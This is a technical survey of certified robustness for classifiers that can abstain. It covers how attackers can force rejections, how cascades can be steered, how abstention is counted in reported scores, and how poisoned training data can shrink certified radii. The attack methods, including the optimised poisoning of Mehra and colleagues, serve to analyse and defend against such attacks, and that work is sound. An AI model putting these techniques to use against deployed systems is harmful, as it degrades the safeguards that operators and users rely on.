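Suppose "stop" scores 5.0 and "yield" scores 3.0, both bounds are 4, and r is 0.14. The score of ⊥ is then 3.0 + 8 × 0.14 = 4.12, so the network answers "stop". The lead of 2.0 gives a certified radius of 2.0/8 = 0.25. A perturbation of 0.12 could shrink the lead to 1.04, below the 1.12 that the check requires, and the network would return ⊥. An attacker would need a perturbation of at least 0.25 to make "yield" outscore "stop".

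Leino and colleagues prove that whenever the network returns an ordinary class, the underlying prediction is constant within r of the input. They also prove a property of the whole network, which they call global robustness. If r = ε/2, no two inputs within ε of each other get different classes, unless one of them gets ⊥. The midpoint between two such inputs is at most ε/2 from each, so if the network answers on both, the underlying prediction at the midpoint must match both labels, and the labels must be the same. A band of ⊥ at least ε wide therefore separates any two classes, and an attacker who moves an answered input by no more than ε can reach the band but not another class.

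A network that returned ⊥ everywhere would also be globally robust, as the paper acknowledges. Training discourages this because ⊥ is never the correct label of a training image, so the network is penalized for returning it. The penalty applies at the training images, so it enlarges the margin around them up to r but does not directly reward the further margin of ε that would protect them from forced rejection.

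On CIFAR-10, with r = 36/255 (about 0.14), the network labelled 77.0% of test images correctly with the check switched off, and 58.4% were both correct and certified. The check therefore rejected 18.6% of all test images even though the network labelled them correctly. The full rejection rate is between 18.6% and 41.6%, depending on how many mislabelled images the check also rejected. A standard gradient attack found adversarial examples for 7.8 of the 18.6 percentage points, so those images were not robust. The images in the other 10.8 points had neither a certificate nor a successful attack, and some may be robust images that the bounds were too loose to certify.

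The share of images that are classified correctly but not certified grows quickly with r. On MNIST, a set of handwritten digits, it was 3.3% at r = 0.3 and 34.2% at r = 1.58.

The condition R(x) ≥ r + ε applies to these networks without any allowance for sampling. The bounds K_i hold over the whole input space, so the radius computed from them also falls by at most one unit for each unit the input moves. Leino and colleagues compute the bounds once after training, and their network certified the whole CIFAR-10 test set in 0.4 seconds, while smoothing took more than ten hours. An attacker therefore cannot slow the certifier and can only send more inputs to whatever handles ⊥.

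### Learning when to abstain

A network can also learn which inputs to reject. *Provably robust classification of adversarial examples with detection* (Sheikholeslami, Lotfi and Kolter, 2021) adds an abstain class to the network's outputs. The network rejects an input when that class scores highest, without computing a certificate. The certificate comes from an offline analysis of each test image, which uses interval bounds to show that every permitted perturbation is either classified correctly or rejected.

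Baharlouei, Sheikholeslami and colleagues (2022), in *Improving Adversarial Robustness via Joint Classification and Multiple Explicit Detection Classes*, set out the condition. Let z_y, z_a and z_k be the scores of the right class, the abstain class and a wrong class k. The image is verified against k if

max(z_y − z_k, z_a − z_k) ≥ 0

for every perturbation up to the permitted size. On each perturbed image, either the right class or the abstain class has to score at least as high as k. The condition puts no limit on how often the abstain class may win. If every perturbed version of a stop sign scores 3.0 for "abstain", 2.5 for "yield" and 1.0 for "stop", the sign is fully verified, and any perturbation at all makes the network reject it.

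An operator who also wants availability can use the same interval bounds to check that the correct class outscores the abstain class throughout the permitted range. This treats abstention as one more wrong class, like the "uncertain" class in the earlier smoothing example. This check does not require a radius of 2ε, because rejection depends only on the scores at the submitted input, not on a region around it. But the image must then meet the ordinary standard of certified classification, with one extra class, so the advantage of having an abstain class disappears.

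The training loss shows how the designers balance these aims. It adds three terms:

- a loss for failing to give the right label under attack
- a loss for failing to give either the right label or an abstention under attack
- a loss for failing to label unperturbed images correctly.

Two weights set the balance among the three terms. Increasing the weight on the second term makes wrong answers rarer and lets the network abstain more readily when attacked, while the other two terms favor answering.

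On CIFAR-10, Sheikholeslami and colleagues reported a provable error below 63.63% for pixel changes of up to 8/255, with an error of 55.6% on clean images. For changes of up to 16/255, the figures were 67.92% and 66.37%. So no attack up to 8/255 can produce a wrong answer on at least 36% of images. These figures do not show how many clean images the network rejects, or how many images an attacker can make it reject.

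Baharlouei and colleagues use several abstain classes instead of one. Adding classes alone did not help because nearly all adversarial examples ended up in a few of them, so they added a loss term that spreads the examples out. Verified accuracy rose by more than 5% on CIFAR-10 and more than 2% on MNIST compared with a single abstain class. An image counts as verified if the worst an attacker can do is get it rejected, so some or all of this gain may consist of images that an attacker can force the classifier to reject.

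### Alerts for adversarial patches

An adversarial patch is a small region, such as a printed sticker, whose pixels the attacker can change freely. These changes are too large for a certificate based on a small radius. *PatchGuard++* (Xiang and Mittal, 2021) describes a system that raises an alert when it detects a patch. *A Survey of Adversarial Defenses in Vision-based Systems* (2025) still lists it among the provable defences against patches.

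PatchGuard++ uses a network in which each internal feature depends on only a small part of the image, so a patch can corrupt only a limited block of features. It slides a mask large enough to cover any such block over all positions of the feature map and makes a prediction at each. If a masked prediction differs from the unmasked one and its confidence exceeds a threshold τ, the system raises an alert. Otherwise it returns the unmasked prediction.

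A clean image is certified if the masked predictions at all positions are correct and have a confidence above τ. Wherever an attacker then places a patch, one of the masks covers all the features it corrupts. The remaining features are the same as those of the clean image under that mask, so the masked prediction is still correct and confident. If the patch has changed the unmasked prediction to a wrong class, the two predictions disagree and the system raises an alert.

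On a certified image, every patch that would have fooled the undefended network is guaranteed to cause an alert, so an attacker can force a rejection with an ordinary patch attack. A patch too weak to change the unmasked prediction can also trigger an alert if it changes one of the masked predictions with enough confidence.

Xiang and Mittal report accuracy at several values of τ but no separate rate of alerts on clean images. Part of it can be worked out, because τ affects only whether the system raises an alert and never which label it returns. Clean accuracy can therefore change with τ only through false alerts on images that the network labels correctly. For a patch covering 2% of the image (2.4% on CIFAR-10), lowering τ from 0.8 to 0.5 had these effects:

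| Dataset | Clean accuracy | Provable accuracy | Additional correct answers lost to false alerts |
|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNette (10 classes from ImageNet) | 96.9% → 95.3% | 87.7% → 92.9% | 1.6 points |
| ImageNet | 62.9% → 60.9% | 28.0% → 39.0% | 2.0 points |
| CIFAR-10 | 84.8% → 78.0% | 68.9% → 76.3% | 6.8 points |

On ImageNet, the system gains 11 points of provable accuracy for the 2.0 points it gives up, which seems a good exchange if only wrong answers matter. On CIFAR-10, it gives up nearly as many correct answers on clean images as it gains in provable accuracy.

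### What rejection is worth

*Detecting Adversarial Examples Is (Nearly) As Hard As Classifying Them* (Tramèr, 2021) shows that letting a classifier reject inputs only doubles the size of the perturbations it can withstand, if computing time is ignored. Tramèr calls such a classifier a detector. A detector is robust on an input at distance ε if it labels the unperturbed input correctly and either rejects or correctly labels everything within ε. He constructs from it a classifier that never rejects and is robust at distance ε/2 on the same inputs.

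The classifier runs the detector on the submitted input x′. If the detector accepts x′, the classifier returns the detector's label. Otherwise, it searches all inputs within ε/2 of x′ for one that the detector accepts and returns the detector's label for that input. If the attacker has moved the original input x by at most ε/2, the search always succeeds, because x is within ε/2 of x′ and the detector accepts x. Any other input that the search finds is within ε/2 + ε/2 = ε of x, where the detector never gives a wrong label.

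Tramèr compares this to error-correcting codes. A code that can detect a certain number of errors in a message can correct half as many, by choosing the valid message nearest to the one received.

In principle, this construction is also a remedy for availability attacks, because it turns every forced rejection into a correct answer, though it halves the perturbation that the system can withstand. For neural networks, however, the search is an intractable optimisation problem. If the operator used an approximate search that sometimes failed to find an accepted input, the system would no longer be guaranteed to answer.

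The reduction also works in reverse. Given a classifier robust at ε/2, one can build a detector for attacks of size ε by rejecting every input that has a differently labelled point within ε/2. The proof is the midpoint argument that Leino and colleagues use. A certifier with r = ε/2 approximates this test but also rejects some additional inputs when its bounds are too loose.

Tramèr's standard requires the system to accept x when there is no attack, so R(x) ≥ r, and never to give a wrong answer under attack, so R(x) > ε − r. Setting r = ε/2 = 0.25 minimizes the larger of these two thresholds. In the ImageNet table above, 51.6% of images meet the standard at this setting, compared with 48.8% at r = 0 or r = 0.5.

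Both this factor of two and the one in the condition R(x) ≥ 2ε come from the triangle inequality. The first lowers the radius needed to withstand attacks of size ε to ε/2, provided the operator counts rejection as a success. The second raises it to at least 2ε when the operator counts rejection as a failure and requires r = ε. Even with r = ε/2, guaranteeing an answer takes a radius of 1.5ε, three times the radius needed to prevent a wrong one.

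Tramèr used the theorem to check published claims. For each of 14 detectors without certificates, he worked out what classifier the reported results would imply. In 12 cases, that classifier was far more robust than any known one. For example, one CIFAR-10 detector was reported to have 75% accuracy against ℓ2 attacks of size 2.9. This implies a classifier with 75% accuracy at size 1.45, where the best known classifier reached 30%. He attributes most such results to weak testing, because many of the designers tried only attacks that did not adapt to the detector.

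For certified systems, the factor of two fits the evidence closely. Sheikholeslami and colleagues' detector had a provable accuracy of 37% at 8/255 and 32% at 16/255. The best certified classifier that Tramèr found had 39% and 33% at half those distances. As Tramèr notes, this is suggestive rather than conclusive. With unlimited computing time, one could certify any robust classifier by checking every point around an input, so a better inefficient classifier would not be surprising. The theorem also does not cover patches, because the usual measure of a patch's size, the number of adjacent pixels it covers, does not satisfy the triangle inequality.

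### Sending the input to another network

A system can also answer without a certificate instead of rejecting the input. In the system of Horváth and colleagues, a selector sends inputs that appear hard to certify to an accurate network whose answers have no certificate, called the core network. The selector measures the entropy of the robust network's class probabilities, or how evenly they are spread, on noisy copies of the input. Each copy with entropy at most a threshold θ counts as a vote for the robust network. Because the selector is smoothed, its decision also has a certified radius. The certified radius of an answer from the robust network is the smaller of the selector's radius and the classifier's radius.

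On ImageNet with θ = 0.1, the selector certifiably sent 45.0% of clean images to the robust network. This decision was certified at a radius of 0.5 for 37.2% of all images and at 1.0 for 31.8%. An attacker with a budget of 0.5 may therefore be able to reroute up to 7.8% of images, about one in six of those sent to the robust network. With θ = 0.3, the selector sent 78.0% of images to the robust network, 70.2% with a certified radius of at least 0.5. The potentially exposed share of those images fell to one in ten, but clean accuracy also fell, from 80.0% to 68.8%.

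If the attacker moves an image to the core network, the user still gets an answer. But the core network has no protection, so an attack on the certificate can become an attack on integrity if the perturbation both changes the route and fools the core network into giving a wrong answer. The attacker may also be able to force abstention by bringing the selector close to a tie on an image for which the two networks disagree. Within the radius that the system reports for an image, the smoothed selector's true choice stays the same, so the selector's certificate protects against a wrong answer. It does not protect against forced abstention, because the selector's sampled votes may look like a tie near the edge of that radius, as Cohen and colleagues warn for PREDICT.

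Without a certified selector, the protection against wrong answers can fail too. *On the Perils of Cascading Robust Classifiers* (Mangal, Wang and colleagues, 2022) studies cascades, which try several certified networks in a fixed order and return the first certified answer with its certificate. Suppose the first network cannot certify an image and the second certifies it as "stop". If the first network certifies a nearby image as "yield", the cascade returns "yield" inside the region it had certified as "stop". The cascade's certificate is then wrong, even though both networks' certificates are correct. The paper presents an attack that makes networks gain or lose certificates in order to steer the input to a chosen network. The attack reduced one cascade's actual accuracy on test images to 11%, although its claimed certified accuracy was 97%.

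### The case for rejecting rather than erring

The designers defend rejection mainly by arguing that a wrong answer is worse, because it looks like any other answer, while a user who sees a rejection knows that something may be wrong. Xiang and Mittal give the example of a self-driving car that detects a patch, alerts the driver and hands back control. Leino and colleagues argue that a network that returns ⊥ is no less useful in operation than an ordinary network behind a certifier, and they hope that it will return ⊥ mostly on inputs unlike any real image. They add that in safety-critical uses, failing to detect even a small fraction of adversarial examples may be unacceptable.

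*An Analysis of Robustness of Non-Lipschitz Networks* (2020) presents a setting in which robust classification is provably hard if the classifier must always answer, but provably possible if it may abstain. It also warns that a high rate of abstention can extend to natural inputs and make the classifier useless. *Robust Adversarial Classification via Abstaining* (Al Makdah, Katewa and Pasqualetti, 2021) proves that in two-class problems, an abstain option can improve robustness only by worsening performance on unperturbed inputs, however the rejected inputs are chosen.

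The measured gains are real but partly reflect a looser definition of success. On ImageNet, PatchGuard++ reached a provable accuracy of 39.0%, compared with 26.0% for the best earlier defence in Xiang and Mittal's comparison. That earlier defence had to return the correct label under attack, while the 39.0% includes certified images on which an attacker can force an alert.

Rejecting is clearly the better choice if attacks are rare and the fallback can handle them. It is harder to justify if the attacker wants the rejection itself. A patch left on a road sign can trigger an alert in every passing car, forcing each driver to take over at a place the attacker chose.

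## How abstention is counted in reported robustness

Xiang and Mittal count an alert on an attacked image as a success, while Salman and colleagues count an abstention as a failure. Each convention suits its purpose, but the same system can get very different scores under the two, and an operator can't tell from either score alone how often the system will answer under attack.

### One test, several scores

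Suppose an operator tests a smoothed classifier on 1,000 images, first unchanged and then after an attack of size 0.5:

| | Right | Abstained | Wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Without an attack | 790 | 80 | 130 |
| Under attack | 600 | 250 | 150 |

The attack turns 170 of the 790 right answers into abstentions and 20 into wrong answers. All other images keep their outcome.

Write c, a and w for the shares of right answers, abstentions and wrong answers under attack, here 0.60, 0.25 and 0.15. Papers report the result in one of four ways:

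- accuracy with abstention as an error: c = 60%
- accuracy with abstention as a success: c + a = 85%
- accuracy on answered inputs: c/(c + w) = 80%
- share of inputs answered: c + w = 75%

Very different systems can get the same value on any one of these scores. A system also gets 60% if it abstains on 400 images and answers the rest correctly, or if it answers every image and gets 400 wrong. A system that abstains on 850 images and is wrong on the rest gets 85% without a single right answer. A system that answers only five images and gets four right scores 80% on answered inputs. The share answered doesn't depend on whether the answers are right. Two of the four scores are enough to recover c, a and w, but only if both come from the same inputs and the same attack.

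The remaining 15% is the robust error with detection. A stricter version, which Tramèr uses, also requires the system to answer correctly when there is no attack. The 80 images it rejected before any attack then no longer count as successes, and the 85% falls to 77%.

### Scores computed from certificates

Certified accuracy needs no attack, because the certified radius R(x) of each unchanged image already covers every attack up to a given size:

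CA(r) = share of test inputs with the right class and R(x) ≥ r

In the example, suppose 560 of the 790 images with right answers have a radius of at least 0.5, and so do 40 of the 130 with wrong answers. The certified accuracy at 0.5 is then 56%, and the certification rate, which ignores the label, is 60%. On those 40 images, the smoothed classifier gives the same wrong answer whatever the attacker does within the radius. These are integrity failures, but the classifier still answers, so the certification rate measures availability more directly.

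The average certified radius (ACR) is the mean radius over all test inputs, with zero for wrong answers and abstentions. It equals the area under the curve of certified accuracy:

ACR = ∫₀^∞ CA(r) dr

If the 790 images have a mean radius of 0.7, the ACR is 0.55. An abstention counts as zero in this average, but a few large radii can make up for many abstentions. A classifier that is right on all 1,000 images, each with a radius of 0.5, has an ACR of 0.50, while one that is right on 300 images with a radius of 1.8 and abstains on the other 700 has an ACR of 0.54.

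### Good scores with almost no answers under attack

Certified accuracy penalises abstentions on the test set, and many papers also report the abstention rate on unchanged inputs. A system can score very well on both measures even if an attacker can make it abstain.

Suppose a linear base classifier with σ = 0.5 gives the right class on 80% of the noisy copies of every test image. Each image has a certified radius of 0.42, so CERTIFY with 100,000 copies would report a certified accuracy of essentially 100% at radius 0.3. PREDICT with 100 copies abstains on fewer than 0.1% of the unchanged images. If an attacker moves every image by 0.3 straight towards the decision boundary, the right class gets only 60% of the votes on average, and PREDICT abstains about 92% of the time. Every certificate still holds, because g returns the right class on every image.

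The clean abstention rate does not bound the abstention rate under attack, because it depends on how many images start near a tie, while the rate under attack depends on how many the attacker can move near one. Certified accuracy does not bound it either, because it describes g, while the user gets the output of PREDICT, which can abstain.

The certified accuracy curve can still give a guarantee against forced abstention when read at a larger radius. For σ = 0.5 and 100 copies, a margin of about 0.36 limited forced abstention to 1% of runs. The smoothed ResNet-50 of Horváth and colleagues had a certified accuracy of 42.2% at radius 1.0. An attack of size up to 0.64 would leave those 42.2% of images a margin of at least 0.36, so, ignoring sampling error in the certificates, it could not make PREDICT abstain on more than 1% of runs for any of them. The certification rate at 1.0 would give an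 equal or higher lower bound on the share of images that get any answer, right or wrong.

### An early table of abstention rates

In 2019, Salman and colleagues published a separate table of how often CERTIFY abstained on CIFAR-10. The table below combines some of those rates with the same models' certified accuracies. Each cell gives the figure for Cohen and colleagues' best model at that radius, then the figure for Salman and colleagues' best model.

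| Radius | Right and certified | Abstained | Neither |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 61% → 73% | 8.0% → 1.7% | 31.0% → 25.3% |
| 1.0 | 22% → 38% | 29.5% → 5.8% | 48.5% → 56.2% |
| 2.25 | 4% → 16% | 29.5% → 13.2% | 66.5% → 70.8% |

The last column, calculated by subtraction, covers the images that got a wrong answer or a certificate smaller than the radius in the first column. At radius 1.0, abstention fell by 23.7 points, but certified accuracy rose by only 16. The new model answered many more images, but some of the additional answers were wrong or certified only at a smaller radius.

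The radius in this table only determines which model is best and does not affect when CERTIFY abstains. The older models' abstention rate is 29.5% at every radius from 1.0 upwards, presumably because the same model won each time. Salman and colleagues also point out that Cohen and colleagues had reported abstention for prediction, where it tends to be lower than for certification. A PREDICT rate from one paper is therefore not comparable with a CERTIFY rate from another.

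### Abstaining on single pixels

A segmentation model labels every pixel of an image, for example as road, car or pedestrian. If one certificate has to cover all the pixels, a single unstable pixel can make the certifier abstain on the whole image. *Scalable Certified Segmentation via Randomized Smoothing* (Fischer, Baader and Vechev, 2021) lets the model abstain on individual pixels instead. The model labels a pixel only if the leading class gets more than a fraction τ of the votes. All labelled pixels have the same certified radius, σΦ⁻¹(τ), which is 0.17 for σ = 0.25 and τ = 0.75.

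Certifying a segmentation takes a separate statistical test for each pixel. A picture from the street-scene dataset Cityscapes has about 2.1 million pixels, so an error rate of 0.1% per test could leave about 2,000 pixels with labels they should not have. Fischer and colleagues use the Holm correction, which limits the chance of even one such error in the whole picture to 0.1%. The stricter tests cause abstentions beyond those that the threshold τ requires, and the reported share of abstentions combines the two kinds.

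They print the abstained share beside the accuracy. On Cityscapes, with images scaled down to a quarter of their length and width, the model reached 84% accuracy and abstained on 7% of pixels at σ = 0.25. At full scale and σ = 0.5, accuracy was 34% and abstention 40%. Their results on ShapeNet, where the model assigns points on the surface of a 3D object to its parts, show most clearly how the two figures are related:

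| Threshold τ | Accuracy | Abstained | Accuracy on answered points |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.75 | 62% | 32% | 91% |
| 0.85 | 52% | 44% | 93% |
| 0.95 | 41% | 56% | 93% |
| 0.99 | 20% | 78% | 91% |

Accuracy falls almost as fast as abstention rises, so it evidently counts abstentions as errors. If so, the last column can be calculated from the other two. On its own, that column makes the four settings look equally good, although the strictest one answers about a fifth of the points.

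The abstention rate also doesn't show which pixels the model abstained on. Between two settings tested on Pascal Context, a set of everyday photographs with 59 scored classes, τ rose from 0.75 to 0.95 and abstention rose from 13% to 30%. Accuracy fell only from 33% to 29%, but mean intersection over union, which weights every class equally, fell from 0.08 to 0.01, so the losses were probably mainly in the less common classes.

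All these abstention rates are for unattacked inputs. Fischer and colleagues state in their theorem that a labelled pixel keeps its output under every perturbation up to the certified radius, but their proof shows only that the pixel's leading class keeps more than half of the votes. Because the model answers only above τ, an attacker within that radius cannot change one label to another but may be able to make the model abstain. With σ = 0.25 and τ = 0.75, the certified radius is 0.17, yet a pixel with 76% of the votes could lose its label after a perturbation of 0.008 if the base classifier is linear. To be guaranteed its label under every attack up to the certified radius, the pixel would need more than Φ(2Φ⁻¹(0.75)), or 91%, of the votes. That share corresponds to twice the certified radius, as in systems that answer only when they issue a certificate.

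### When abstaining would flatter a defence

Jin and colleagues, who apply smoothing for privacy, use two conventions in one paper and give a reason for each.

In Jin and colleagues' first experiment, a classifier marks people in a medical insurance dataset as high-risk or not, and an attacker tries to infer a person's age from the answer. The certified radius measures privacy, and queries on which CERTIFY abstains have no radius. Jin and colleagues therefore report abstentions separately and argue that leaving them out would overstate the guarantee. With 1,000 noisy copies, the abstention rate rose from 0.09% at σ = 0.1 to 8.12% at σ = 1.0, where it was 3.63% with 5,000 copies.

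The larger number of copies also raised accuracy at σ = 1.0, from 81.95% to 84.21%. These accuracies are almost certainly shares of all queries, with abstentions counted as errors. If they were shares of answered queries, right answers would have risen by 5.9% of all queries, while answered queries rose by only 4.5% of all queries. If abstentions count as errors, about half of the newly answered queries got a right answer, as one would expect for near-ties between two classes.

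In two further experiments, the system returns the majority label for every query and never abstains. In one, the attacker reconstructs a typical face of a person in the training data by submitting synthetic images and watching how the label changes. In the other, the attacker trains a copy of the model on the labels it returns. Jin and colleagues force a label so that refusals, which might make either attack fail, are not mistaken for an effect of the privacy method. With forced labels, smoothing lowered the success rate of face reconstruction from 73% to 4%.

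The same objection applies to any score that counts abstention as a success, because part of the score may come from refusing to answer. But the accuracy figures from these experiments don't carry over to a system that may abstain, because Jin and colleagues used only 10 or 100 noisy copies. With 10 copies, and α = 0.01 as in their first experiment, PREDICT would answer only if all ten votes agreed.

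### A gap made mostly of abstentions

*Traffic-Aware Randomized Smoothing for LLM-Based Network Intrusion Detection* (Li, 2026) certifies language models that classify network connections as normal traffic or one of several types of attack. An attacker can set some features of a connection directly, such as the port and the sizes of the packets sent, but not others, such as the size of the server's reply. Li adds noise only to the features that the attacker controls and compares this with standard smoothing, which adds noise to all features. Li deliberately counts abstentions as errors in certified accuracy, to penalise unstable votes as well as wrong labels.

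The table shows three of the six comparisons, at radius 0.05 and σ = 0.25. LLaMA3-8B and Qwen3-8B are language models with eight billion parameters each. Each cell gives the figure for noise on controllable features first, then the figure for noise on all features. The last column is again calculated by subtraction.

| Traffic data and model | Right and certified | Abstained | Neither |
|---|---|---|---|
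| CIC-IDS-2018, LLaMA3-8B | 76% / 4% | 8% / 68% | 16% / 28% |
| HIKARI-2021, LLaMA3-8B | 82% / 33% | 3% / 15% | 15% / 52% |
| RT-IoT2022, Qwen3-8B | 10% / 9% | 60% / 27% | 30% / 64% |

On CIC-IDS-2018, the gap in certified accuracy is 72 points, and abstention accounts for 60 of them. On HIKARI-2021, the gap is 48 points, but abstention accounts for only 12, and most of the rest comes from wrong answers or very small radii. Certified accuracy alone does not show this difference. An operator may be able to reduce abstentions with more noisy copies or steadier votes, but would need a better model to correct wrong labels.

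On RT-IoT2022, the two systems have almost the same certified accuracy, but the first sends 60% of connections to the fallback and the second sends 27%. The second is not clearly better, because 64% of its results are wrong or barely certified. The first system requires more than twice as much labour if a human analyst reviews every abstention, while the second gives many more wrong or weakly supported answers if nobody does.

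Much of the 72-point gap also comes from how Li set up the comparison. Both systems used the same language model, which Li had trained with noise on the controllable features only, so noise on the other features was new to it. When Li trained the comparison model with noise on all features, its certified accuracy rose from 4% to 57%. This reduced the gap to 19 points, and Li puts the remaining difference in abstention at 19 points as well. Most of the original 68% abstention therefore came from the training mismatch. On HIKARI-2021, the comparison model trained with noise on all features reached 99% and surpassed Li's method with LLaMA3-8B.

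Abstentions count differently in two of the paper's other measures. Smooth accuracy is the share of connections for which the leading class is correct, including those on which the certifier abstains. For LLaMA3-8B on RT-IoT2022, smooth accuracy is 36% and the abstention rate is 78%. These add up to 114%, so at least 14% of connections count as correct even though the system gave no answer. The median certified radius excludes abstentions. For the same model and data, it is 0.045 over the 22% of connections that got an answer. If abstentions counted as zeros, as they do in the ACR, the median would be zero.

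The abstention rate can also change while certified accuracy barely changes. For Qwen3-8B on CIC-IDS-2018, Li reports an abstention rate of 14% in one place and 23.1% in another, both for the same noise level and 200 copies, and both with a certified accuracy of about 68%. Using 1,000 copies instead of 200 lowered the abstention rate from 23.1% to 17.5% but raised certified accuracy by only 0.6 points.

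Li also attacked the smoothed models, but the system in that test took a majority vote of 20 copies and did not abstain. In one configuration, 91.4% of the connections that the model had classified correctly kept their label under attack, while its certified accuracy was 67.5%. Li warns that the first figure leaves out connections that the model got wrong before the attack, while the second counts every connection. The abstention rates all come from unattacked traffic, and nearly all from test sets with 40 connections per class. In a real network, normal traffic usually far outnumbers attacks, so the analysts' workload depends mostly on how often the system abstains on normal connections.

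### Figures that would show availability

To judge availability, a reader needs the counts of right answers, abstentions and wrong answers for the same inputs with and without an attack, and how many inputs moved from one group to another. In the constructed example, the system answered 920 images before the attack and abstained on 170 of those afterwards, a forced abstention rate of 18.5%. Total abstentions alone can understate the number of forced abstentions. The total rose by 170 here, from 80 to 250, but it would have risen by less if the attack had also turned some of the original 80 abstentions into wrong answers.

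The abstention rate also depends on what the attack was designed to do. An attacker who wants abstentions can stop at the near-tie that comes before a wrong label. In the example, this would probably have made the system abstain on the 20 images that ended up with wrong answers, raising the rate to 20.7%. Other images may also have come close to a tie at a point where the attack didn't stop. An attack on labels therefore gives only a lower estimate of the abstention rate that an attacker aiming for abstention could achieve.

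A stronger attack than the one measured may exist, so the measured result should be reported with a guaranteed lower bound. For a system that requires a radius r, this bound is the certification rate at r + ε. For PREDICT, it is the certification rate at a radius of ε plus the margin for the number of noisy copies used in operation.

The seriousness of a given abstention rate depends on the fallback. If a human review takes 5 seconds, as in the earlier example, the constructed system averages about 0.4 seconds per image at its clean abstention rate of 8% and about 1.26 seconds at 25% under attack. The attack roughly triples the reviewers' work but raises the number of wrong answers only from 130 to 150.

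## Poisoned training data that shrinks certified radii

An attacker who can tamper with the training data may be able to cause more rejections without changing any inputs. If the poisoned data make the base classifier's votes less one-sided, certified radii shrink on ordinary inputs, and a system that requires a certified radius r rejects more of them. Mehra, Kailkhura and colleagues (2020), in *How Robust are Randomized Smoothing based Defenses to Data Poisoning?*, built an attack that shrinks the certified radii of a whole class.

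Ordinary poisoning, which aims to reduce accuracy, has little effect on the accuracy of a classifier trained for smoothing. When Mehra and colleagues used it on the ship images in CIFAR-10, a normally trained network's accuracy on ships fell from 92.7% to 0.4%. When they trained on the same poisoned images with Gaussian noise added, as Cohen and colleagues do for their base classifiers, accuracy on ships was 88.4%, compared with 88.8% with clean training data. To harm such a classifier, the attacker has to account for the robust training when designing the poison.

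### Optimising the poison through the victim's training

The attacker chooses poisoned images u that solve a problem on two levels:

minimise ACR(θ*(u)) over u, with no pixel changed by more than ε

where θ*(u) minimises the robust training loss L on the clean data plus u

At the lower level of the optimization, the victim trains on the data to obtain network parameters θ*. At the upper level, the attacker seeks a low average certified radius on clean images of the target class. Every poisoned image keeps its correct label. With brightness scaled from 0 to 1, the limit ε is 0.1 on MNIST and 0.03 on CIFAR-10, so a person looking through the CIFAR-10 images would see ships labelled "ship".

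The attacker needs a gradient to improve the images step by step, and vote counts do not provide one because they change in jumps. Mehra and colleagues therefore replace the votes with the network's class probabilities, averaged over the noisy copies. If q_y is this average for the right class and q_k the highest average for any other class, the "soft" radius is

(σ/2)(Φ⁻¹(q_y) − Φ⁻¹(q_k))

Suppose the network gives "ship" probabilities of 0.90, 0.60 and 0.55 on three noisy copies. If the last probability drops to 0.51, all three votes still go to "ship", but the average falls from 0.683 to 0.670, so the soft radius shrinks.

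A poisoned image affects the ACR only through the trained parameters. The chain rule gives

dACR/du = −(∂²L/∂u∂θ)(∂²L/∂θ²)⁻¹(∂ACR/∂θ)

From right to left, the factors describe how the ACR depends on the parameters and how the trained parameters respond to a change in the images. The middle matrix has a row for every network parameter and is too large to invert, so the attack solves the corresponding linear equations approximately. Each cycle of the attack consists of a few training steps, a few steps on these equations and one update of the images, with each pixel's change limited to at most ε. Occasionally the attack restarts the network from new random weights, because the poison has to work on a network that the victim trains from scratch.

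### Why the attacker moves a class away from the boundary

Mehra and colleagues solve the problem exactly for a linear classifier in one dimension. The victim fits a line wx + b to the labels −1 and 1 by least squares and puts the decision boundary where the line crosses zero. A least-squares line passes through the point whose coordinates are the mean input and the mean label. When the two classes are the same size, the mean label is zero, so the boundary lies halfway between the class means.

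Suppose those means are −1 and 1, so the boundary is at 0. The attacker wants to shrink the radii of the negative class and can move each negative training point by at most 0.2. By the theorem, the best poison moves every negative point by −0.2, away from the positive class. This lowers their mean to −1.2 and moves the boundary to −0.1. Moving the points towards the positive class would shift the boundary to the right and enlarge the radii.

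Since the certified radius of a linear classifier is the distance to the boundary, a clean negative input at −1 now has a radius of 0.9 instead of 1.0, and a clean negative input at −0.05 gets the wrong label. In general, a shift of ε reduces the radius by ε/2. Moving half of the negative points by 0.4 has the same effect as moving all of them by 0.2, because only their mean affects the boundary. The attacker has a second solution once ε is at least the gap between the class means, which is 2 here. It can then move the negative points past the positive ones, which makes the classifier swap the labels on the two sides of the boundary.

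Small changes add up over many pixels. Mehra and colleagues calculate that, in two dimensions, a shift of 0.1 in each coordinate shortens the distance to the boundary by 0.1/√2, or about 0.07. With d coordinates, and class means that differ equally in all of them, the reduction is ε√d/2. A CIFAR-10 image has 3,072 values, so ε = 0.03 could shorten the distance by up to 0.83, which is more than the ACR of the CIFAR-10 models they attacked. Real class means do not differ equally in every coordinate, and a neural network is not linear, but the calculation shows why an invisible change might be enough to shrink certified radii.

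Offline certification can also mislead the operator if the test set comes from the same poisoned collection. In the example, the negative points in such a test set are centred on −1.2, and a typical one has a radius of 1.1. The operator would see radii rise from 1.0 to 1.1, while the radii of clean inputs fell to 0.9.

### Results on digits and ships

The main experiments target the digit 8 in MNIST and ships in CIFAR-10. The attack alters the whole target class, about a tenth of the training set (roughly 4,500 of 45,000 images on CIFAR-10). Mehra and colleagues trained five networks from different random starts in each setting. They then ran CERTIFY on 500 clean test images of the target class, using 100,000 noisy copies of each.

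The experiments covered three training methods. Gaussian augmentation adds noise to the training images. MACER adds a term to the training loss that rewards a larger certified radius. SmoothAdv is the adversarial training method of Salman and colleagues. The control was a "watermark", a faint overlay of pictures from other classes on the target images, limited to the same ε. The table gives the results for ships at σ = 0.25. Each cell shows the ACR, then the share of images classified correctly with a certified radius above zero.

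| Training method | Clean data | Watermarked | Poisoned |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gaussian augmentation | 0.521, 85.8% | 0.470, 83.2% | 0.059, 26.8% |
| MACER | 0.593, 83.8% | 0.486, 77.0% | 0.379, 72.4% |
| SmoothAdv | 0.504, 78.8% | 0.441, 70.2% | 0.271, 55.8% |

With Gaussian augmentation, the watermark causes about a ninth of the loss in ACR and the optimisation causes the rest. For MACER, the watermark causes half of the loss. The poison for MACER may have been weaker than possible because the attack simulated training with two noisy copies per image, while the victim used 16. The SmoothAdv victim, however, used a low-compute version of the method, with one noisy copy and two attack steps per image.

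Across all settings on both datasets, the average certified radius fell by between 25% and 89%. Four of the MNIST results do not reach the drop of more than 30% stated in the abstract.

The attacker does not need to know how the victim will train. Poison designed for any one of the three methods also lowered the ACR under the other two. Poison designed for Gaussian augmentation, the simplest of the three, transferred especially well. Images optimised on a 20-layer network also worked on networks with 56 and 110 layers.

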